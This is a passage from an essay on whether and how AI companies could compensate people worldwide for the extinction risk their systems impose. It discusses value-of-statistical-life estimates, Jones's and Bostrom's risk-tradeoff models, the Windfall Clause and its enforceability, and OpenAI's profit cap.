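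Bostrom's own later proposal also doesn't rely on the principle. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) suggests that companies developing artificial general intelligence should be open to investors from all over the world. Bostrom's reasons are that existing property rights are strong, that wide ownership has advantages, and that governments and companies might adopt the plan. He acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could buy shares for them, and if AI made its owners astronomically rich, one slightly generous investor could provide for everybody. However, someone who buys a share at its market price has paid for what she gets and receives nothing for the risk, while someone who can't afford a share still has to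 rely on other people's generosity.

The writer Wei Dai objected that this plan would reward the leaders and early investors of AI companies for increasing the risk of extinction. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a post from October 2025, Bostrom replied that governments don't currently tax people for raising that risk. He added that it might be bad to punish people financially, after the fact, for responding to the incentives they faced. He thought praise and condemnation were better tools, but accepted that higher taxes would be compatible with his plan if they were not close to 100%.

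Bostrom's reply is about punishment and does not address the girl's claim. The Risk Compensation Principle was a proposal to change policy, so the absence of such a tax today is not an argument against it. A government could also avoid retroactive punishment by announcing a charge now on risks that companies have yet to take. But his reply suggests that he would not want to recover very much from those who took the risks.

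The risk argument reappears briefly in Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026). They argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, on five grounds: human rights, the duty to do good, the unfairness of being born in a poor country, humanity's common stock of knowledge, and the injustice of the world economy. They also list other arguments that they lack the space to explore, including that new technologies expose people to widely dispersed risks, for which compensation is "potentially owed".

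Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's main case makes the risk argument seem less necessary, but it also makes repayment harder. If they are right, the girl in the village is entitled to a share of AI's benefits even if AI is perfectly safe. A company that gives her that share has met a claim she already had, but has not compensated her for the danger. Likewise, if the driver who hit the fence already owed his neighbour $200, he could not settle both debts by handing over that $200.

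## How large a payment would have to be

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick offers a test that a company could use to tell whether it had repaid the girl in Azerbaijan in full. A payment fully compensates someone for another person's act if the act and the payment together leave her no worse off than she would have been with neither. If a driver knocks down a fence worth $300, he must pay the owner at least $300 to compensate her fully.

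### What the test can and cannot show

Hayenhjelm finds two ideas in Nozick's test. The "no worse off" reading depends on how well the person's life goes, so the driver can replace the fence or provide something equally useful. The "would not mind" reading depends on her own preference, so the act is permissible if she is indifferent between being left alone and being harmed and paid.

The first reading makes it easy to exploit poor people. If someone lacks food and schooling, providing them can leave her better off overall, almost whatever else the provider does to her. Under this reading, it would cost a company far less to repay the girl in the village than to repay an engineer in California.

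The second reading treats a guess about someone's preferences as if it were her consent. Acting on such a guess seems fine when borrowing a partner's umbrella in pouring rain, because the partner has lent things willingly before. AI companies have no such history with eight billion strangers, so they could only work out what it would be rational for people to accept, or look at what similar people have accepted. Hayenhjelm argues that even perfect knowledge of a person's preferences would not be enough. A voter who has read only one candidate's programme may prefer that candidate today, but nobody else may cast her vote on that basis, because it is up to her to decide when she knows enough. Similarly, a villager who would take $10,000 today for a 1% risk of death might first want to ask what the 1% estimate is based on.

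A sum that passes Nozick's test may therefore be large enough and still not give the company permission to impose the risk. The sum is still worth estimating, because a pledge far below it cannot be full compensation on either reading.

### A first estimate

Governments already put prices on small risks of death. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Despite this misleading name, the EPA, the US environmental regulator, explains that it estimates what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying and does not put a dollar value on individual lives.

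One can estimate compensation by multiplying the risk of death by the value of a statistical life. Suppose AI exposes everyone to a 1% risk of death, and the value of a statistical life is $1 million, a round number set far below the American figure because most people in the world are much poorer than Americans. Each person would be owed $10,000. For 8.2 billion people, the total is $82 trillion, about as much as the world produced in 2017.

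The official American value is much higher. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department has since updated, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The bill depends heavily on both the value and the risk:

| Risk of death | Each person, at $1 million | Everyone, at $1 million | Each person, at $14.2 million | Everyone, at $14.2 million |
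| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion | $14,200 | $116 trillion |
| 1% | $10,000 | $82 trillion | $142,000 | $1,160 trillion |
| 10% | $100,000 | $820 trillion | $1.42 million | $11,600 trillion |

Actual pledges are tiny by comparison. At the lower value, the Windfall Clause's sample sum, about $60 a person, would compensate for a risk of roughly 1 in 17,000, and the OpenAI Foundation's assets, about $20 a person, would compensate for a risk of 1 in 50,000.

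Uncertainty about these prices does not reduce what a company owes to zero, and the true figure could as easily be above the estimate as below it. A company could still object that the prices are too uncertain to use. The EPA took a similar position in January 2026, when it stopped calculating the monetary value of lives saved by rules on two air pollutants, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported.

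A harder problem is that what people will pay to avoid a risk depends on what they have. If payments were based on what each person would pay, a rich American would get many times as much as the girl for the same chance of death. This might satisfy the "no worse off" reading, since a smaller sum does more for a poorer person. But it is hard to call the difference fair when the company is putting equally long lives at risk.

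### Why the estimate fails for large risks

Regulators designed this method for small changes in risk. The EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024) describe policies that slightly lower each person's chance of dying, and analysts add up those changes across a population. The Regulatory Review's *New Recommendations for Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions* warns that people easily misread the result as the value of saving someone for certain, rather than the value of reducing that person's risk by, for example, 1 in 10,000. Multiplying $14.2 million by a 100% risk implies that a person would accept certain death for that amount, which hardly anybody would do.

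The method starts to fail well before the risk reaches 100%. The more money a person has, the less an extra dollar does for her, and the larger the risk, the less likely she is to live to spend it. Paying to avoid a risk also differs from accepting money to bear it. Someone with $50,000 can't pay more than that to escape a danger, however much she fears it, but she can refuse any sum offered for facing it.

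These effects can limit how much risk money can compensate for. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones gives numbers from which this limit can be calculated. Jones takes the value of a statistical life to be about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

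Being dead counts here as 0 units of wellbeing, and her present life as 6. Economists use a number, γ (gamma), to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, a value Jones often uses, her wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is her consumption as a multiple of what it is today. Doubling her consumption raises her wellbeing to 6.5 and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of money can raise it to 7.

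Suppose a company exposes her to a risk p of death and promises her unlimited wealth if she survives. The wealth is no use to her if she dies, so her expected wellbeing is (1 − p) × 7. She is at least as well off as before only if this is at least 6, which means p can be at most 1/7, or about 14%. No sum of money can compensate her for a larger risk.

For smaller risks, the same assumptions imply that her consumption would have to rise to (1 − p)/(1 − 7p) times its present level to compensate her. The table shows how much extra she would need every year, alongside a simpler estimate that multiplies the risk by the value of a year of life, which here is six times $40,000.

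| Risk of death | Extra per year, by multiplication | Extra per year, allowing for the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,600 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $18,500 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $80,000 |
| 14% | $33,600 | $1.68 million |
| 15% | $36,000 | No sum is enough |

Multiplication works well at 1%, gives less than a third of the right answer at 10%, and is useless at 15%.

The limit depends on γ. If γ is 3, it falls to 1 in 13, or about 8%. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, there is no limit. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however much she already consumes. Compensating her for a 50% risk of death would take about 400 times her present consumption, or $16 million a year if she now consumes $40,000, and any risk short of certain death could be compensated. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. It does seem unlikely that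 doubling a billionaire's consumption would add as much to his wellbeing as doubling a schoolteacher's would add to hers.

These figures describe an average American and don't apply to everyone. With γ at 2, the formula implies that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, would be better off dead. Many people live on less than that and want to go on living, so the formula must be wrong for them. But there is still some limit to the risk that money can repay for anyone whose life it can improve only by a limited amount.

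### Growth as payment

Jones uses these ideas to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. He considers total welfare rather than compensation, but everyone in his models shares equally in the growth, so his answers also give a rough idea of when growth would repay a typical person for the risk.

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. With logarithmic utility, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

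His second model avoids guessing the risk. Society faces a single gamble when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Unlimited consumption at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2, the limit for unlimited consumption is 7.1%, half of the one in seven derived above. The limit is lower because people would also grow richer without AI. In Jones's model, ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise their average wellbeing from 6 to 6.5, after he discounts the future, so unlimited wealth adds half a unit instead of a whole one. Nozick's test requires the same adjustment, because it compares a person's situation with what she would otherwise have had. Under that test, a company could not count growth that would have happened without AI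 as part of its payment to the public.

### Longer life as payment

The best reply is that AI might give people longer lives as well as more money. Jones considers AI that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3. Extra years can make up for a risk of death much better than extra money can, because a person can keep enjoying more years long after more purchases stop making much difference.

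Bostrom (2026) takes this reply much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He argues that, for them, building superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's is now, about 0.07% a year, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

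This calculation has the same form as the one that gave a limit of one in seven. In both, if a benefit would make life k times as good, the largest risk it can compensate for is 1 − 1/k. Unlimited wealth makes life 7/6 times as good, so the limit is one in seven. If every year of life counts equally, 1,400 years are 35 times as good as 40, so the limit is 97%. The limits differ so much because Bostrom's simplest model puts no ceiling on the value of extra years.

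People probably don't value years in this way. Bostrom himself says that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. If someone regards 1,400 years as three times as good as 40, the highest risk of death she would accept is 67%, and if she regards them as only a tenth better, it is 9%. Bostrom rejects the view that life is like a cup that is full at around 70 years, on the grounds that old age is now so often a time of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence of how they would value their thousandth year.

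Bostrom's more complicated models allow for some of this. They include a preference for years that come sooner, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and a modest decline in the value of each additional year. The preference for sooner years matters a great deal for compensation. At a 3% annual discount rate, which he calls medium, the 97% limit falls to about 44% if life gets longer but no better.

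### Compared with what?

Nozick's test compares a person's situation with what it would have been without the act. Bostrom gets his 97% by assuming that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. But a company can usually wait and make its system safer, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long it should wait.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% today and safety research reduces it by a fifth each year. Bostrom's formula, which weighs this progress against the deaths that occur in the meantime, gives a best delay of about three years, by which time the risk is about 10%. A person's remaining life expectancy is then about 1,169 years with the delay, 1,120 with an immediate launch and 40 with no launch. A company that launches immediately therefore gives her about 1,080 more expected years than no launch would, but 49 fewer than the delay would, and that loss is larger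 than the 40 years she can expect to live without a launch.

A company that describes the benefits of AI as payment for the risk has to say what else it could have done. If the same benefits were available three years later at half the risk, they can't compensate someone for the extra risk of going early, since she would have received them anyway. Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should quickly build AI that could be launched, then pause for months or a few years to make it safer before they deploy it fully. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, for example by driving research into secret military programmes. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

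People also differ widely from his average. If a safe superintelligence gave everyone just 20 more years, an 80-year-old with 8 years left would have 28, and launching it would raise her life expectancy as long as the risk was below 71%. Her granddaughter, with 70 years left, would have 90, so her limit would be 22%. At a risk of 40%, a launch would lengthen the grandmother's expected life and shorten the granddaughter's. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. But if compensation is owed to each person separately, a gain for the grandmother does not repay the granddaughter.

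The girl in the village might also never receive the treatment. Bostrom's main calculations assume that a successful launch lengthens everyone's life, and he sets aside most questions about who gets the benefits. If only rich people could afford the treatment, the girl would face the same chance of extinction and have only 40 years left even if all went well. A firm commitment to provide the treatment to everyone would do far more for her than the $60 or $20 above, so longer life is an argument for sharing AI's benefits as well as for building AI.

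Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper ignores both future generations and what living people want. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that the paper does not discuss consent. He had earlier called for a democratic decision, and now specifies that companies should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's comparison with surgery supports Häggström's point about consent, because a surgeon who operated against a patient's will would wrong her even if she lived to be 100. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper concedes that its focus on living people's interests is only one part of a fuller moral view.

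### Paying for the same risk again and again

All these calculations concern a single gamble, but AI companies release new models several times a year. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, introduced the "Faust parameter" in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?* A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2%.

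Some readers took this as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he had meant only the risk he would accept. He also estimated a probability of around 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it would seem acceptable for the next, and for every release by every rival company. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be about 49% (0.98^35). To keep the total risk down to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

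The risks may not be independent. If the same safety method works for all the models or for none, surviving the first few releases is some evidence that the rest will be safe. But later models will be more capable, and a method that controlled the early ones may fail on them. So the figure of 35 is an illustration, not a forecast, but the total risk will still usually be much larger than the risk of any one release.

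Each release also makes compensation for the next one more expensive. With γ at 2 and a 2% risk per release, the average American needs about $5,600 more a year to make up for the first. That money improves her life, so she has more to lose and needs a larger raise for the second. By the seventh, she needs to be consuming about $450,000 a year, eleven times as much as at the start. No amount is enough for the eighth, so companies that each add only a 2% risk can together impose a risk on the public that no payment could make up for.

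In practice, people might accept less each time instead of demanding more. Hayenhjelm observes that someone who suffers repeated wrongs can come to doubt her own worth, and may then settle for smaller and smaller payments. If the public accepted less with every release, that would not show the releases were becoming safer.

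## The Windfall Clause: its terms, sums and enforcement

The $60 a person that would compensate for a 1-in-17,000 risk of death comes from a worked example by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) in *The Windfall Clause*. They propose that AI companies sign a contract promising to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The other party, which they call the distributor, would use the money for the benefit of humanity. Signing would be voluntary. A university or a state that built very profitable AI could sign too, but the paper focuses on private companies.

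A company's obligations depend on its annual profit before tax, measured as a share of everything the world produces that year. Profits count as a windfall at roughly 1% of world output, a level they could not find that any company had ever reached. (OpenAI's profit cap was a related device, but it limited what each investor could earn.)

Like O'Keefe's 2019 talk, the Windfall Clause report is mainly concerned with inequality and lost jobs, and mentions risk only in passing. According to its conclusion, a concentration of AI profits would be undesirable partly because humanity "will have borne the risk of innovations along the way". Elsewhere, the report suggests that the Clause might help to compensate people whom innovation harms. The Clause can therefore plausibly be read as repayment for risk, but this is a minor theme of the report, and the amount a company owes under the formula does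 not depend on how dangerous its AI is.

### The formula

The formula works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher bands of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their rates only as an illustration. In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Share owed | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
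| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit, and would owe it again every year that its profits stayed so high.

O'Keefe and colleagues had six aims for a formula of this kind. Outsiders should be able to check what a company owes. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, so that a profit that looks huge today does not count as a windfall in a much richer world. Payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems AI causes. They should start at a token level before the windfall arrives, which gives everyone practice and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound. A company that earns more should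 always keep more. Signing should not leave a company unable to compete with rivals that have not signed.

The total owed depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. In the same $268 trillion economy, a single company earning 5% of world output would owe about $2.2 trillion, but five companies earning 1% each would owe a total of about $120 billion, one-eighteenth as much. That makes sense if the aim is to break up a concentration of wealth, but much less if it is to compensate people for risk, because five companies racing one another probably expose people to at least as much danger as one company alone.

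Three possible distributors have been sketched. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts from different countries to make grants to the most cost-effective projects. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to goals such as ending poverty and hunger. A Windfall Trust, the only one of the three that would give the girl in Azerbaijan a claim of her own, would have every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary.

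### Why signing costs so little

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching these profits by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion a year for ever. If each year of waiting takes 10% off the value of a payment, the whole stream is worth about $65 billion when the company signs, and a 1% chance of owing it costs $649 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

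But if the promise costs the company very little in expectation, the people it is meant to benefit can expect very little from it. Divided among 8.2 billion people, $649 million is about eight cents each, compared with the earlier estimate of $10,000 for a 1% risk of death.

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They reply that some benefits do not depend on any money being paid, since people might worry less about AI if they knew they had been promised a share. They add that the public has less reason than shareholders to discount the distant future. But even with no discount, a 1% chance of $60 a year is worth only 60 cents a year. And it would be odd to count reassurance as repayment for a danger that remains.

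The low expected cost also matters legally. American company directors must act in the company's interests, so it is unclear whether they may promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts usually defer to directors and accept that gifts can benefit a company by earning goodwill. But the gifts must be reasonable, and the courts have used the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A company that earned 5% of world output would owe 16% of its profit under the Clause.

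O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year in which the company had been worth only $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, which would have been an absurd salary for the head of such a small company, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them. Shareholders would have only about three years from signing to sue, so a lawsuit that waited for the windfall would probably come too late.

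No court has ruled on a contract like this, and the argument gets weaker as a windfall gets more likely. A board that tells investors its company is about to transform the world economy would struggle to convince a judge that enormous profits are very unlikely. It would also give up much more by signing, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues thought in 2020 that their project was urgent.

### Could a pledge make the race safer?

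The Clause might do more good by reducing the danger than by compensating people for it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model of an AI race.

In the model, each company has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the world avoids disaster. A company gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures how much the company minds losing. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster.

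When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A company can be more careful if it is far ahead or if its rivals don't much mind losing. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, for example, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose that all the companies pledge a share t of the prize to good causes, and that each values a donated dollar at 1 − d of a dollar it keeps. The loser misses out on less, because the winner keeps less and some of the prize goes to causes they both care about. In effect, e shrinks to e × (1 − t)/(1 − td). If d is 0.2, so that companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents, the formula gives these results:

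| Share pledged | Chance of disaster | Value to the winner | Value to a loser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A larger pledge benefits everyone, even the winner, who is better off with part of the prize than with the right to all of a prize that will probably never arrive. But the $5 trillion company in the worked example would give up only about 10% of its profit, and a pledge of that size barely changes the risk of catastrophe.

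The table assumes that the companies already know who is ahead. If they sign before anyone knows, only a pledge of the entire windfall guarantees full safety. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two companies would both still be better off making that pledge if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Companies generally have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors. Once they learn who is ahead, they rarely want to scrap the pledge, though the leader may want to negotiate a smaller one.

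The model assumes that there is a single winner, that only the winner's safety matters, and that a disaster leaves every company with nothing. It also assumes that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, that the pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign, and that everyone trusts the winner to pay.

I find the assumptions about how much companies value donations harder to accept than any of these. If a company cares only about its shareholders' money, d is 1, e does not shrink, and the race is as dangerous as before. In the model, winners and losers also value the donations equally. But a chief executive who expected to choose the causes would have an extra reason to win. So would one who mainly wanted power, since the Clause shares out profits but leaves control of the AI with the company.

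### Making the winner pay

In 2020 the AI researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company would have a strong incentive to escape the Clause. A company with annual profits of $11 trillion might rationally spend up to $10 trillion to get out of it for a single year. Less would be at stake under the illustrative rates, but $488 billion a year could still fund a very large legal effort. The contract's drafters have to work years in advance, on an ordinary budget. If they spent $10 million, a company spending $10 trillion would outspend them a million to one.

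Leike doubted that any legal system had faced such a mismatch. In the McLibel case, McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet. It reportedly spent several million dollars against their £30,000 or so, a ratio of less than a thousand to one, and the campaigners lost.

O'Keefe was not convinced, partly because once the best lawyers have made the best available case, spending another billion dollars on a lawsuit adds little. He also thought it mattered who was suing. Eight billion people with $60 each at stake would find it hard to organise, but a single distributor owed $488 billion would have a strong reason to sue. The contract could require the company to pay the distributor's legal fees, and could copy protections that lenders use, such as rules on accounting and on where the company is based. He thought the best option was to turn the claim into a security, which investors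 can trade. Ordinary people who held such securities could sell them before anyone knew how AI would turn out, but in his version the distributor would hold the claim for them.

A well-funded claimant still needs a court that can act against the company. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. Among other precautions, they suggest giving distributors access to any AI that would otherwise give the company an advantage in litigation.

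A company might also try to avoid its obligation without going to court. It could book its profits through an affiliate that had not signed, but the contract could bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary. Paying out the windfall as dividends would not work either, since a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities, which include its debt under the Clause.

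A company that has signed the Clause could sell its AI to a firm that has not, but its shareholders would come out ahead only if the buyer paid more than the AI is worth. Suppose the AI is worth $9 trillion and the Clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving the shareholders $3 trillion. The sale price counts as profit, so the Clause would take two-thirds of that as well, and a sale at $9 trillion would also leave them $3 trillion.

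This protection depends on everyone knowing what the AI is worth. Suppose a large shareholder thinks one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, and hardly anyone else agrees. She could press the company to sell the division early, for a modest price, to a firm that has not signed the Clause. If the buyer paid in its own shares and the company passed them on to its shareholders, those shareholders would still own part of any windfall but owe nothing under the Clause. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper with the same title as the 2020 report, concede that careful drafting may not close every loophole.

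### The remedies problem

A distributor that wanted to challenge such a sale would have to sue before any windfall existed. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a project shelved in 2023, a law student considers how the Clause would fare in England, where Google DeepMind is based. The student sees no obstacle in English directors' duties, but fears that the lack of good remedies could make the Clause "practically unenforceable".

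If the company has already earned a windfall and refuses to pay, the distributor can sue for a known sum. Damages are harder to win for a breach that comes before the windfall. English courts award them for losses that both sides knew, when they signed, were not unlikely to follow from a breach, and they disregard any chance that amounts to "remote speculation". The company's best defence would therefore be that a windfall was very improbable, the same improbability that made the Clause cheap to sign and lawful in Delaware.

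The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, which is a court order to carry out the contract. English courts grant such orders at their discretion, mainly where money would be an inadequate remedy, and the Clause is itself a promise of money. They will not order the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer, or to keep a promise to someone who gave nothing in return for it.

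So a company may save money by breaking the contract. If it owes $488 billion and thinks there is a 60% chance that a court will make it pay in full, refusing to pay saves it about $195 billion on average, minus legal fees.

The student considered several fixes. The contract could state that both sides agree a windfall is not remote speculation. But English courts strike down penalties, which are terms that punish a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A judge might consider it a penalty to demand billions of pounds over profits that would probably never have existed. Alternatively, the two sides could name a panel of experts in advance to decide what the distributor had lost. But the company would want AI sceptics on the panel. It would also know more about its own prospects than the panel, and could break the contract whenever it thought the experts' estimate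 was too low.

Payment in shares looks more promising, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. Existing shareholders might have to approve the new shares by a 75% majority, though approval would be easy at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns outright. However, shares in a company that has already sold its most valuable division may not be worth much.

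O'Keefe and colleagues also like shares because they protect the company's ability to raise money. Investors might avoid a company that had promised to give away its windfall, but under a share-based Clause the company could offer new investors a type of share with first claim on the profits. The public would then be paid only after those investors.

Competition law also poses a small risk. If AI companies publicly encouraged one another to sign, the British regulator might decide they were colluding, which would make the contracts void. The student thinks this unlikely but advises companies not to publicise their signatures or recruit their rivals. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for the Clause, since O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to sign largely for the goodwill, and in the model by Bova and colleagues every competitor has to join.

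### What has come of the idea

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, including OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report. In May 2025, the online reference entry *Windfall Clause*, which credits Bostrom with the idea, still described the clause as a proposed mechanism.

One of the three sketched distributors has become a real organisation. In *The Windfall Trust*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, says it has been designing a fund that would belong to all of humanity. Everyone would be entitled to a share. The fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and eventually aim to guarantee everyone a minimum income. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Even the world's most profitable company was then several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% threshold, so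 the Trust had no prospect of windfall payments soon.

The new organisation has since turned towards governments. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* catalogues policies that states could adopt if AI disrupted their economies. Several proposals from 2026 also rely on governments instead of voluntary pledges. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), written from inside Google DeepMind, compares eleven policies for governments and societies to consider. A related research paper with the same title recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose incomes fall below a set level. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026) reports a survey of Americans in which most respondents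 would go further and force AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund.

A government can tax a company without its consent, and a public fund that already holds shares in the company does not have to sue for a promised donation. But O'Keefe and colleagues chose not to rely on taxation alone, because governments spend most of what they raise on their own citizens. Under a national scheme in Britain or the United States, the girl in Azerbaijan would probably receive nothing unless her own government found a way to tax a foreign company.

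## OpenAI's profit cap and the shares that replaced it

OpenAI had already promised to share extreme profits when the Windfall Clause report came out in 2020. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, benefits all of humanity. Its founders together pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's November 2023 article *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a for-profit company and capped the profit investors could take from it.

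### A hundred times the investment

OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times the money they put in, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. If an investor's share of the profits on $10 million came to $3 billion, she would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower caps with later investors, and it capped employees' returns too.

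Investors rarely make 100 times their money, so this promise mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI thought this was possible, and expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

The same announcement mentions several dangers of AGI, including machines that pursue goals their operators specified badly, and malicious people who take over AI systems. But OpenAI offered the nonprofit's share as a way to spread the benefits and did not connect it with these dangers. The only risk it linked to a return was the investors' own, when it called their multiple of 100 "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Bostrom and his co-authors had used "commensurate" to describe what the girl in Azerbaijan should receive in return for a risk to her life. Treating the nonprofit's share as repayment for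 that kind of risk is therefore an outsider's reading of OpenAI's promise.

Investors had to sign agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, a published set of principles, came before their returns. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. But OpenAI kept the freedom to change the arrangement "as the world changes". The Economist reported that the company could also reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI. The nonprofit might then have received nothing the whole time OpenAI was developing AGI and exposing people to the risk.

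### Did the cap get looser?

The 100x cap applied only to the first round of investors, which did not include Microsoft, soon to become the largest investor (Fortune, 2019). The cap for new investors at first became much lower. The post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Sam Altman saying in 2021 that it was in "single digits now".

The Economist later reported that a rule change would instead raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* attributes the same claim to another news outlet, The Information, but adds that OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged the change. The increase is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

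If the reports were right, the change was large. Ten annual rises of 20% would take a cap of 100 to about 619, and 25 would take it to about 9,540. Few companies grow by 20% a year for long, so an investor who had not reached her cap early might never reach it. Suppose her holding is worth half her cap and grows by 15% a year. After ten years the holding has roughly quadrupled, but the cap is more than six times as high, so her holding is worth only about a third of it. The nonprofit would be further from receiving any money than it was ten years earlier, even though the company had done very well.

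### The recapitalization of October 2025

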